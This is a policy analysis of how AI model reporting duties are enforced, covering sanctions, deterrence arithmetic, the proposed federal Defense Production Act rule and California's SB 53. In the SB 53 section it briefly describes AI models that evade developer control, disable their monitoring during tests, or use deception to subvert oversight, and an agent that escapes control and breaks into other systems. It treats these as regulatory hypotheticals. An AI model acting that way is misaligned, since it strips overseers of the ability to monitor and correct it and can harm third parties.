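# Making AI model reporting mandatory: enforcement powers in the United States and other countries

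## What makes a reporting duty enforceable

AI model reporting means telling a government or the public what a powerful AI model can do, how its developer tested it, and what has gone wrong since. For years this was voluntary, but several governments now require it by law, which raises the question of what an authority can do to a developer that files nothing.

These laws concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. "Most capable" is hard for a court to apply, so legislators usually set a compute threshold instead. This is the number of training operations (the arithmetic steps computers perform to build a model) above which a law applies. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, set the threshold at 10^26. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth of that. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses 10^26 and adds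 a revenue test for its heavier duties.

Counting the operations used to train a model has mostly practical advantages. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and that whoever runs the data center may be able to check it. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill. The report gives compute only limited support, because a fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms become more efficient and does not account for how many people use a model or for what. It favors using compute, if at all, as an inexpensive first filter.

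Once a model meets the law's threshold, the law can require its developer to report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards before release, to submit risk assessments at regular intervals while the model is in use, and to report incidents within hours or days. Release reports and periodic assessments have visible due dates, so an authority that knows who its developers are can notice when one is missing. Incident reports are harder to enforce because incidents follow no schedule and often only the developer knows that one has occurred. Most enforcement problems start with this gap in the authority's knowledge.

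### The parts of an enforceable duty

To enforce a reporting duty, an authority needs a covered party within the courts' jurisdiction, a reporting trigger it can check, a deadline, a recipient for the reports, a way to detect failures to report, and a sanction.

A reporting duty is hard to enforce against a developer with no office or assets in the country, because the developer can ignore its courts. Some laws therefore make foreign companies appoint a domestic representative, a person or company inside the country who answers to its authorities. The duty also has to be in a legally binding text. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey that leaves out the United States and China, reports that ten of its twenty jurisdictions have no incident reporting duty of their own. Three of the four duties it lists for Brazil are in a bill that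 has been before the legislature for more than three years.

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers to obtain audits of automated tools they use in employment decisions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) shows that the city left much open, including what access auditors get and what evidence they should collect. The law's trigger is more damaging for enforcement, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. Bommasani and colleagues blame this kind of self-selection for "null compliance", where an audit is missing and an outsider cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was never covered by it.

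Incident duties have the same weakness, because a deadline has to run from a specific date, and an incident's start, end and detection can be weeks apart. The European Commission's reporting template asks for all three dates, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). It initially asks only for what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report. This is sensible because a developer can then no longer use an ongoing investigation as a reason not to report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes deadlines that range from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

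Legislators can most easily underfund the body that receives the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. Far fewer companies develop frontier AI, but someone still has to read their reports and ask for missing information.

A company may also fail to report at all. An authority can issue an investigative subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony before it files a case. It can also inspect premises and systems, or require an outside auditor to do so. These powers work best when the authority already suspects something, and it has no reason to suspect a well-kept secret. Employees can fill that gap by revealing what the company withheld. But many whistleblower protections cover only violations of law, so an employee who reveals that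 a company broke its own safety policy may have no protection. Under a reporting duty, the company's silence is itself a violation of law, so existing protections may cover an employee who reveals it.

Reporting is the lightest form of control, and governments can go further. Registration puts the developer or its model on an official list before business begins, so the authority knows whom to expect a report from. Under an approval requirement, the developer cannot release a model until the authority has approved that particular model. A license covers a company or an activity, and the authority can withdraw it. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME$^{2}$D Model* (2025) compares such tools with those of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses, inspects and takes enforcement action. It also points to a proposal by Anderljung and colleagues for licenses to develop or deploy frontier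 AI.

Under a reporting duty, a developer can release a model and file the paperwork late, which leaves the authority waiting. An approval requirement shifts the delay to the developer, who may not release the model until the paperwork is in. The authority can also spot an unapproved product on the open market without a subpoena. It cannot so easily spot a model that a company uses only in-house, and approval before release does not by itself reveal later incidents.

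### Sanctions

If a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue learns of a reportable incident and does not report it for 90 days, the consequences it can face depend on the kind of sanction the law provides.

A fixed civil penalty is a sum, usually capped, that a court or regulator orders a violator to pay to the state without a criminal conviction. It is simple to apply, but it doesn't vary with the violator's size. A $1 million penalty equals what the example developer earns in about 13 minutes. The total also depends on how the statute counts violations, since failing to report for 90 days might be one violation or 90.

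Daily penalties settle that question by growing until the report arrives. At $10,000 a day, the example developer would owe $900,000. But by day 60 the company already faces a large penalty, and it may prefer to keep hoping that nobody finds out. A discount for companies that report late but unprompted would reduce this problem.

Penalties set as a share of turnover scale with the company's size. One percent of the example developer's annual turnover is $400 million. The European Union fines providers of general-purpose models this way. The statute has to specify whose turnover counts, or a corporate group can reduce its penalty by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with little turnover.

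An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, enforced by punishment for contempt. If a report is missing, a court can order the developer to file it. This gets the information out, but the court can only make the order once the authority knows that the report is missing, so an injunction gives developers little extra reason to fear detection. It matters more when a judge can also order the developer to stop running a model.

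Criminal liability for false statements reaches individuals, and a company cannot serve a prison term on an employee's behalf. Prosecutors usually have to prove that the person knew the statement was false. This liability also has a gap that bears directly on the example, because a developer that files nothing has ordinarily not made a false statement.

Personal certification by executives can close that gap. If a chief executive must certify every quarter that the company has reported all the incidents it knows of, and the company has kept silent about one, the next certificate will be a false statement signed by the chief executive. American securities law already requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' periodic financial reports. Executives who must sign also tend to question their staff first.

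Loss of market access is the heaviest sanction. If a tenth of the example developer's revenue came from one country, each month of exclusion would cost it about $330 million. Exclusion is also one of the few sanctions that work against a foreign company with no assets the country can seize. But it hurts the developer's customers too, and the threat is weaker than the figure suggests if the authority would never dare to carry it out.

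### When silence pays

The usual way to compare these sanctions is a simple inequality. Let G be what the developer gains by staying silent, p the chance that the authority finds out, and F the penalty if it does. Silence pays when

G > p × F

Suppose the example developer saves $10 million by not reporting, and the chance of detection is 20 percent. A penalty capped at $1 million then has an expected cost of $200,000, one fiftieth of the gain. Rearranging the inequality gives F > G / p, so the penalty would have to exceed $50 million to outweigh the gain. Even if detection were certain, a developer facing the $1 million cap would still be $9 million better off not reporting.

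| Penalty for 90 days of silence | Sum due if caught | Expected cost at 20% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of $1 million | $1 million | $200,000 |
| $10,000 a day | $900,000 | $180,000 |
| $600,000 a day | $54 million | $10.8 million |
| 1% of annual revenue | $400 million | $80 million |

Only the penalties in the last two rows exceed the $10 million gain. For this developer, any penalty of just over 0.125% of revenue would exceed that gain.

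*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) uses a similar product to model how much effort a vendor puts into preventing harm. ρ is the probability that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in usable form, and μ is the scale of the enforcement exposure that follows. The vendor's added expected exposure is μρq, where q depends on its own efforts to reduce risk. Any positive μρ increases the vendor's effort, up to a ceiling, but narrow scope, under-reporting or weak follow-up can reduce μρ to almost zero. ρ is fixed in the model, but in practice the vendor can influence it considerably, and the more it stands to lose if the regulator learns of an incident, the more it gains by hiding one. Heavy penalties for the incident itself therefore raise G, so the penalty for failing to report has to rise with them.

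The inequality leaves out several factors. Customers may leave a company that hid an incident, and people harmed by the incident may sue it. Both add to the cost of being caught, although reporting can also bring bad press and lawsuits, and avoiding them is often part of G. Discovery may also wipe out the gain. If the developer keeps the $10 million only when nobody finds out, the penalty needed falls from $50 million to $40 million. Managers do not always weigh costs as the company would, and some people obey the law because it is the law. The largest omission is probably that the formula describes a developer that knows it has a reportable incident and decides to keep quiet, while many missing reports have more mundane causes.

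### Under-reporting in other fields

Bommasani and colleagues warn that compliance has been low in other fields even where reporting is mandatory, and give adverse vaccine reactions as an example. The 2016 review they cite covers reporting systems for adverse drug events in general, so it supports the vaccine example only loosely. Government auditors have since produced firmer numbers.

In the United States, employers must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) about a work-related death within 8 hours, and about an in-patient hospitalization, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance* (2018) cites estimates that half or more of severe injuries went unreported. Massachusetts health officials checked amputations against workers' compensation records and found that employers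 had reported 38 of the 120 most serious cases. Many smaller employers did not know about the rule. Others chose not to report because they thought not reporting would cost them little. OSHA's standard penalty for not reporting a severe injury was indeed low, at $1,000 until March 2016 and $5,000 afterwards, with a maximum of $7,000. The auditors also sampled 21 cases reported 2 to 47 days after the incident and found that OSHA should have imposed a penalty in 17 of them but did not.

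Small fines are not the only reason that reports go missing, though. Medicare, the federal health insurance program, can cut payments to hospitals that fail to report certain infections, a sanction that grows with the hospital's business much as a turnover fine does. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, a July 2025 report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), covers harm events that hospitals had already recorded in their own systems. Hospitals had reported only 5 of the 15 events that they had to report, with four of nine going to the federal program and one of eight to the states (two events fell under both duties). The sample is tiny, so the reasons are more useful than the rate. When the inspector general asked about the missing federal reports, hospitals either wrongly believed that the infection did not meet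 the definition or could not tell whether anyone had reported it. Hospitals never recorded many other harm events, and a higher fine for not reporting would do little about those. The inspector general's companion study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, traces many of these gaps to narrow definitions of harm.

Nursing homes look more like the calculating firm that the formula assumes. They failed to report 43 percent of falls that led to major injury and hospitalization, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (September 2025). The government publishes each home's fall rate for families to compare, which gave homes a reason not to report falls, and the homes with the lowest published rates were the least likely to have reported them. The office could measure this only because it had Medicare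 hospital claims, which the homes did not control. An incident inside an AI company may leave no comparable outside record unless a victim noticed it or a cloud provider kept logs.

Medical device makers are perhaps the closest match for AI developers because they are large companies with lawyers and compliance staff. They have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, serious injury or malfunction. US researchers examined 4.4 million of their reports from late 2019 to the end of 2022, and the BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (March 2025) summarizes the results. Manufacturers filed 71 percent of the reports on time, 4.5 percent between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1 percent later than that. Most of the rest had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. These figures overstate compliance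 because the database leaves out events that manufacturers never reported. The most urgent hazards must be reported within five working days, but outsiders cannot check whether manufacturers meet that deadline because, as MedTech Dive notes, the FDA's database does not indicate which reports fall under it.

Periodic reports can also go unfiled. GAO, the congressional audit office, estimated that employers had filed no injury summary for more than half of the establishments that had to file one. Even the number of establishments that had to file was an estimate. Registration would ease that problem, which should also be smaller with a few dozen AI developers than with hundreds of thousands of workplaces.

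Some regulators try to reduce the benefit of staying silent instead of increasing the penalty. European aviation law pairs mandatory reporting with non-punitive treatment of the people who report, and removes their identities from the reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for incidents under the AI Act, and contrasts it with the Biological Weapons Convention, where fear of exposing intellectual property has led to under-reporting. It is uncertain how far the aviation approach would work for AI. Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting systems to work best for risks that both the reporter and the regulator want to reduce. Airlines and their regulators both want fewer crashes, but an AI developer has more reason to keep quiet about an incident that might delay a product or help a plaintiff.

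## The federal reporting rule proposed under the Defense Production Act

In 2024 the United States came close to a national reporting duty for frontier models without a new law from Congress. In Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require AI developers to report on their most powerful models. An executive order needs legal authority to bind private companies, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president influence American industry for national defense.

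The job went to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls. BIS began with a mandatory survey, sent on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would have made this reporting a permanent requirement.

### What developers would have had to report

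The executive order defined "dual-use foundation models" partly as models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. That test would have encouraged the same self-selection as New York City's audit law, but the proposed rule used a compute threshold instead. A company would have had to notify BIS if it carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months.

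The rule would also have required anyone who acquired, developed or came to possess a large computing cluster to report it. This applied to clusters whose machines were networked at more than 300 gigabits per second and that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At that peak speed, a cluster would take just under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, though real training runs are slower. From these reports, BIS would have known who could train a frontier model, which would have been useful if one of those companies then reported no training. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

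The proposed rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. Universities could have been covered too. The rule would not have covered foreign companies that trained their models abroad. BIS therefore would not have needed them to appoint US representatives, but it also would have learned nothing about their models.

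Companies would have to file notifications by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, and include their plans for the following six months in each one. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and 7 days to answer any clarifying questions, with extensions on request.

The questions had to cover four topics:

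- training activities, planned or under way, and how the company protects them against sophisticated attackers
- who owns and holds the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and how they are secured
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful, and the safeguards the company added
- other information about safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

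The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could go beyond these topics. Its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) says the tests should look for capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rule's preamble adds the possibility of a model replicating itself.

After one notification, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. BIS would have noticed a missing confirmation without needing to know anything about the company's models, but this requirement would not have exposed a company that never sent a first notification. The rule also set no deadline for reporting incidents, so a developer whose model caused serious harm would have had no duty to report it until BIS asked. BIS could not have used the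 rule to stop the model's training or release.

### The survey power and its penalties

Congress never voted on AI reporting, so the rule's legality depended on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4555). Subsection (a) lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. He can use these powers as he finds necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, including to gather information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

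The Act defines "national defense" broadly, to include energy production, homeland security and space, and Congress has added the protection of critical infrastructure. In 2012, President Obama delegated the Act's power to obtain information to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603, and the department passed it on to BIS.

BIS then had to connect AI models to defense. It argued that manufacturers already use AI in aircraft, signals intelligence and cybersecurity software, so the government needs to know which models exist and whether they are reliable and hard to sabotage. It also wanted to know what an adversary could do with them. This last point matters most to the argument, because it lets BIS treat safety test results as information about the defense industry.

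Willfully failing to provide information required under the Act is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine was set decades ago, and the example developer from the previous section earns that much in about eight seconds. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

General federal sentencing law raises the maximum fine for an organization convicted of a misdemeanor of this class to $200,000, or twice what it gained from the offense if that is more. Suppose again that the developer saves $10 million by not reporting and that the chance of detection is 20 percent.

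| Maximum fine | Sum due if convicted | Expected cost at 20% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| General limit for organizations | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Twice the gain | $20 million | $4 million |

In every row of the table, a company gains more by not reporting than it would expect to lose in fines. A fine of twice the gain outweighs the gain only if the chance of detection is above one half, and prosecutors would have to prove the size of the gain to a jury. The prison term probably worries executives more than any of these fines, but prosecutors would have to show that the person acted willfully.

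If BIS sent a company questions and got no answer, however, it would detect the violation immediately and could go to court. The low fine is a bigger problem with a company that BIS has never heard from. A company that answered falsely would risk prosecution under the general federal law on false statements, which carries up to five years in prison.

The Paperwork Reduction Act could also have blocked enforcement. It bars penalties for ignoring a federal information request that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS planned to use the number it already had for its industrial surveys, and estimated that respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the new questions.

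### The objection that a survey power was regulating safety

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned the order's use of the Act months before BIS proposed its rule. One complaint was that the Act concerns production, not restrictions. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, argued in its comment on the rule that the Act is an emergency statute and should not be used outside emergencies for purposes unrelated to defense production.

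The history gives this objection some force. BIS has mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries, each ending in a report. It had studied the AI industry once before, in 1994. The new rule looks more like supervision than a survey, because it had no end date and BIS could change its questions as the technology changed.

Bullock (2024) replied for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. He accepted that critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy, but thought the case against its legality was weak. Nothing in the Act requires a survey to end, and presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. He quoted Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, who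 predicted in 2021 that using section 705 on AI companies would be controversial but also called the authority strong and clearly written.

Bullock also doubted that anyone would sue. The challenger would probably have to be one of the AI companies covered by the rule, and none of the leading ones had objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times, to have more time to answer, and to have its submissions handled securely. OpenAI wanted standardized questions and limits on how the government could use the answers. Both companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily.

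His reading of the statute is persuasive up to a point. A military customer would also ask about a model's reliability and security, so a court would probably have accepted questions on those topics. BIS would have had a weaker case for questions less related to defense, and the rule set no clear limit on what BIS could ask. The companies' goodwill also did not rule out a later challenge, since a company facing prosecution could have raised the same legal objections in its defense.

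### What happened to the rule and the Act

The courts never had to decide this question. Bullock had expected the reporting duty to last unless the next administration scrapped it, and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. BIS never finalized the rule, which AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed as a proposal two months before the revocation.

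Revoking Biden's order ended the instruction to collect reports, but Commerce still has the power to collect them under Section 705, a statute, and a 2012 delegation that did not depend on the order. BIS still surveys defense industries. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), according to Newsroom America. A president could therefore order AI developers to report again, and the next president could cancel that order, both without asking Congress.

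The Act has become less dependable because most of it expires unless Congress renews it. Those parts lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress then extended them to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that do not expire. Section 4555, which contains the survey power, is not one of them, so in the long run that power also depends on renewal.

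Trump most recently renewed the Act in early September 2026, when he signed a stopgap budget law. The text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the Act's end date to December 11, 2026, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) confirms that the signed law extends defense production authorities. The Act was therefore still in force at the start of December. By then, the White House had asked Congress to include exceptions in another stopgap lasting until March 31, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

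H.R. 7688 would renew the Act for longer, until September 30, 2031. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. The Senate had no companion bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

### Other existing federal powers

Other federal agencies can already demand information from AI companies. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) examined whether existing powers could together track and license frontier models. They concluded that these powers could not, and expected a complete system to need new legislation. Reporting is a more modest goal than licensing, so some of these powers come closer to achieving it.

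The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is probably the most useful agency. Section 6(b) of its founding statute lets it order companies to file special reports, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies about companion chatbots. It could use the same power to request test results and incident records from frontier developers.

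The FTC's orders are slow to enforce, and the penalty is small. A company that misses the deadline gets a notice, and if it still hasn't filed 30 days later, it owes a daily penalty. The statute sets this at $100, which is roughly $700 after inflation adjustments, or about $63,000 over ninety days. The more serious threat is that the FTC can have the Justice Department seek a court order. The FTC also needs clearance from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more companies the same questions, which makes it awkward to impose a standing duty on the whole industry.

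If a developer promises to publish safety tests before every release and then doesn't, the FTC can also treat the promise as a deceptive practice. But it cannot force a company to make the promise, and a company that says nothing about safety usually deceives nobody, unless its silence makes something else it said misleading. A cautious lawyer might well advise a developer to promise less for this reason. A first violation typically leads to an order about future conduct instead of a civil penalty, though breaking that order can cost more than $50,000 per violation.

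On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. In an investigation, the FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which are a form of subpoena, and ask a court to enforce them. This can reveal what a company knew about a past incident, but it does not require the company to report future incidents.

A company that needs an export license has to tell BIS what it wants to send abroad and to whom, and BIS can attach reporting conditions. The controls cover software and technical data as well as goods. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind that rule. Even under that rule, a developer could have kept its weights on American servers and sold access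 over the internet, which generally does not count as exporting them. Export controls are therefore a poor way to learn about tests or incidents in the United States.

Emergency economic powers have a similar foreign focus. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him block transactions in which foreigners have an interest and demand reports about them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using this law to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models, but the Biden administration never finalized the proposal. The law would be much less suited to dealing with a safety problem in an American developer's own laboratory.

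A section of the Communications Act of 1934 goes further and lets the president seize or shut down electronic devices in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues think these devices might include computers and servers, but that the power is unlikely to be used for AI oversight. Using it would stop a model without requiring the developer to report anything about the model.

Securities law comes closest to requiring automatic incident reports. A listed company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, although the Attorney General can delay disclosure for national security or public safety. "Material" means important to investors, and the company makes that judgment first. For the example developer, a $10 million loss is 0.025 percent of annual revenue, so the developer might well conclude that investors don't need to know.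 The rule also concerns attacks on the company's own systems and data, so it probably wouldn't apply if the developer's AI agent broke into another company's computers and left the developer's own systems unharmed. A developer with no publicly traded securities usually has no such duty.

The government can also write reporting duties into its contracts, including deadlines for reporting incidents, and end a contract if the developer doesn't comply. Bullock and colleagues rated the use of funding conditions as reasonably likely. For a company that depends on federal work, losing a contract could be a stronger sanction than anything in the Defense Production Act, but a developer that sells nothing to the government could ignore these terms.

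## California's frontier AI law, SB 53

Since January 1, 2026, California has had a standing reporting duty, which the federal government lacks. The duty comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. Only a few state bills had addressed potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and SB 53 was the first of them to become law, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank.

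SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. It makes developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks but lets them decide how to do so. Legislators also cut the bill back shortly before they passed it, and several of the cuts weakened enforcement. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the cuts to lobbying by the technology industry. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the final version, lists them and describes them as a response to "opposition concerns".

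### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much computing power. The total includes later fine-tuning and other material changes to the model. It seems to count only the computing power the developer itself uses, so a company that lightly adapts someone else's model is probably not covered.

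Most of the heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer whose revenue jumps from $300 million in 2025 to $2 billion in 2026 therefore doesn't become "large" until January 2027. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million.

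Developers don't have to register or tell the state that they have crossed either threshold. This matters little for the best-known companies, but California has no sure way to notice an obscure developer that trains a very large model and files nothing. Starting by January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Only the Legislature can adopt those recommendations, because a late amendment removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

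The statute doesn't specify where a developer must be based. Under general American law, California courts can hear any claim against a company that is incorporated or has its headquarters in the state, and claims against other companies that arise from their business there. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), so California courts can hear any claim against it. During negotiations over its corporate restructuring, OpenAI also promised to stay in California, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

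A Texas developer that sells its model to Californians would probably be liable for not publishing a transparency report, since it released the model in California too. It would have a better defense if it used the model only in its own Texas offices. SB 53 would be harder to enforce against foreign developers, because it doesn't require them to appoint a representative in the United States.

### What developers must file

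| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Before or at deployment | The public |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
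| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Notice of imminent danger | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework", describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must cover ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, so no outsider has to check whether the framework is adequate or the company follows it.

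Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can put all this in a system card, the document that many already publish with a new model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for a purpose other than developing or evaluating it, so a company that uses a frontier model only in-house does not have to publish a report on it.

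The summaries of risk from internal use partly fill that gap. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses itself. It can set another "reasonable" schedule by notifying the office in writing, and the law doesn't require the office's approval. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public.

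An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use of a model was involved. Developers can amend it later. The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, which is fair to a developer that could not have known sooner but also rewards making little effort to find incidents. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The text is unclear on whether the developer must then also report to the Office of Emergency Services, though a cautious developer would.

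Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not give the state a new power to demand that version, so the Attorney General would have to use general investigative powers to get it.

The Office of Emergency Services can also let developers meet SB 53's incident reporting requirements by following a federal law or guidance document with requirements that are at least roughly as strict. The federal document doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal requirements violates SB 53 as well.

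### What counts as a critical safety incident

The duty to report incidents covers only critical safety incidents, which the law defines in four parts. Three of these apply only after someone or something has been harmed.

One part covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be reportable under this part. This is strange, because the best time to warn the authorities is before anyone uses the stolen model.

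Another covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
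- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The statute excludes lawful federal activity, falls in share value, and harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form. It is less clear on whether the actual harm has to reach 50 casualties or $1 billion. A developer would argue that a catastrophic risk has not materialized until the harm reaches one of those thresholds. The Attorney General could reply that this part of the statute mentions only "harm", so a smaller attack also counts if it could easily have become a catastrophe. A court seems more likely to accept the developer's reading, because the thresholds are part of the definition of the risk.

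A third part, "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", has no minimum number of victims but does not cover property damage. Some summaries, such as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, include major property damage, which the enacted text does not. If an agent escaped its developer's control and wiped a hospital's records, the incident would fall under this part only if a patient was injured or died as a result.

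Only the fourth part can be met without actual harm. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", because researchers often try to provoke deception to study it. Other evaluations are not excluded. If a model disabled its monitoring during a test of its hacking skills, the developer could not rely on the exclusion unless the test was also meant to provoke that deception. The developer could still argue that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

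The developer makes all these judgments first. Members of the public can also report incidents, which could help when an outside victim notices an attack. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but it may ignore those from the public.

### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and only against a large frontier developer. The penalty applies to four kinds of violation: failing to publish or send a required document in compliant form, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the developer's own framework. The amount depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but cannot fine anyone.

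The example developer, with $40 billion in annual revenue, would therefore pay at most $1 million for one missing report, or 0.0025 percent of its revenue. The $10 million maximum in the earlier version would have been only 0.025 percent.

The statute does not define what counts as a single violation, however. The most natural reading is one violation per unreported incident, because the penalty applies to a developer that "fails to report an incident". The Attorney General could also allege other violations based on the same events. If the developer's framework promised to report incidents to the state, not reporting one would breach the framework. If the developer then announced that it was following its framework, it would be making a false statement. Three violations would bring the maximum penalty to $3 million, or an expected $600,000 at a 20 percent chance of detection, which is still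 far below the $10 million that the example developer gains by not reporting.

Counting each day as a separate violation would reverse this result. A developer that stays silent for 90 days after discovering an incident is 75 days late, so it could owe up to $75 million, or an expected $15 million. But legislatures that want daily penalties usually write them into the statute, and California's did not here. The Attorney General could cite SB 53's liberal-construction clause, but that would be a weak basis for multiplying a penalty by 75. Without daily counting, he would need more than 50 separate violations to make silence unprofitable in this example.

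SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The statute doesn't limit this ban to official filings or other particular documents, so a blog post or an interview might count. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Legislators added a late exemption to both rules for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Both rules are civil, and SB 53 doesn't require executives to certify anything personally.

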